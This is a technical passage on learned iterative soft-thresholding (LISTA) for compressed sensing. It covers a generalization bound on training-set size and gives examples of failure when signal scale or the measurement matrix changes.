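where $\mathcal S$ is the soft-thresholding step. The original algorithm has $W_1 = I - A^TA$ and $W_2 = A^T$. The learned version, known as LISTA, trains both matrices and the thresholds on pairs of signals and measurements. A more restricted version keeps A and trains only an orthonormal basis in which the signals should be sparse.

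Training introduces a second sample count, the number N of training signals. For the restricted version with L layers, Chou and colleagues give a bound on how much larger the average error on new signals can be than the error on the training signals. Its main term is of order

$$B\sqrt{\frac{nd\log(L^2)}{N}},$$

where B is the greatest length of a signal. Depth hardly matters, but N has to be large compared with nd. With n = 152, d = 10,000 and ten layers, bringing this term down to a tenth of B would take about 700 million training signals, leaving out constants. In practice, far fewer may be enough, because the bound covers every basis that training could choose.

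The bound applies only to new signals from the same distribution as the training signals, and the network can fail on others. For example, training on signals with entries near 1 might lead to thresholds of about 0.1. If the columns of A have length 1 and a new signal's only nonzero entry is 0.05, the first layer sets everything to zero and the later layers never recover the signal. Basis pursuit, by contrast, works equally well at every scale. A change in the measurements can also cause failures. The restricted version contains A explicitly, so an engineer can insert a new matrix, although the learned basis may suit it less well. In LISTA, the trained matrices depend on A, so a scanner with a new sampling pattern generally requires new training.
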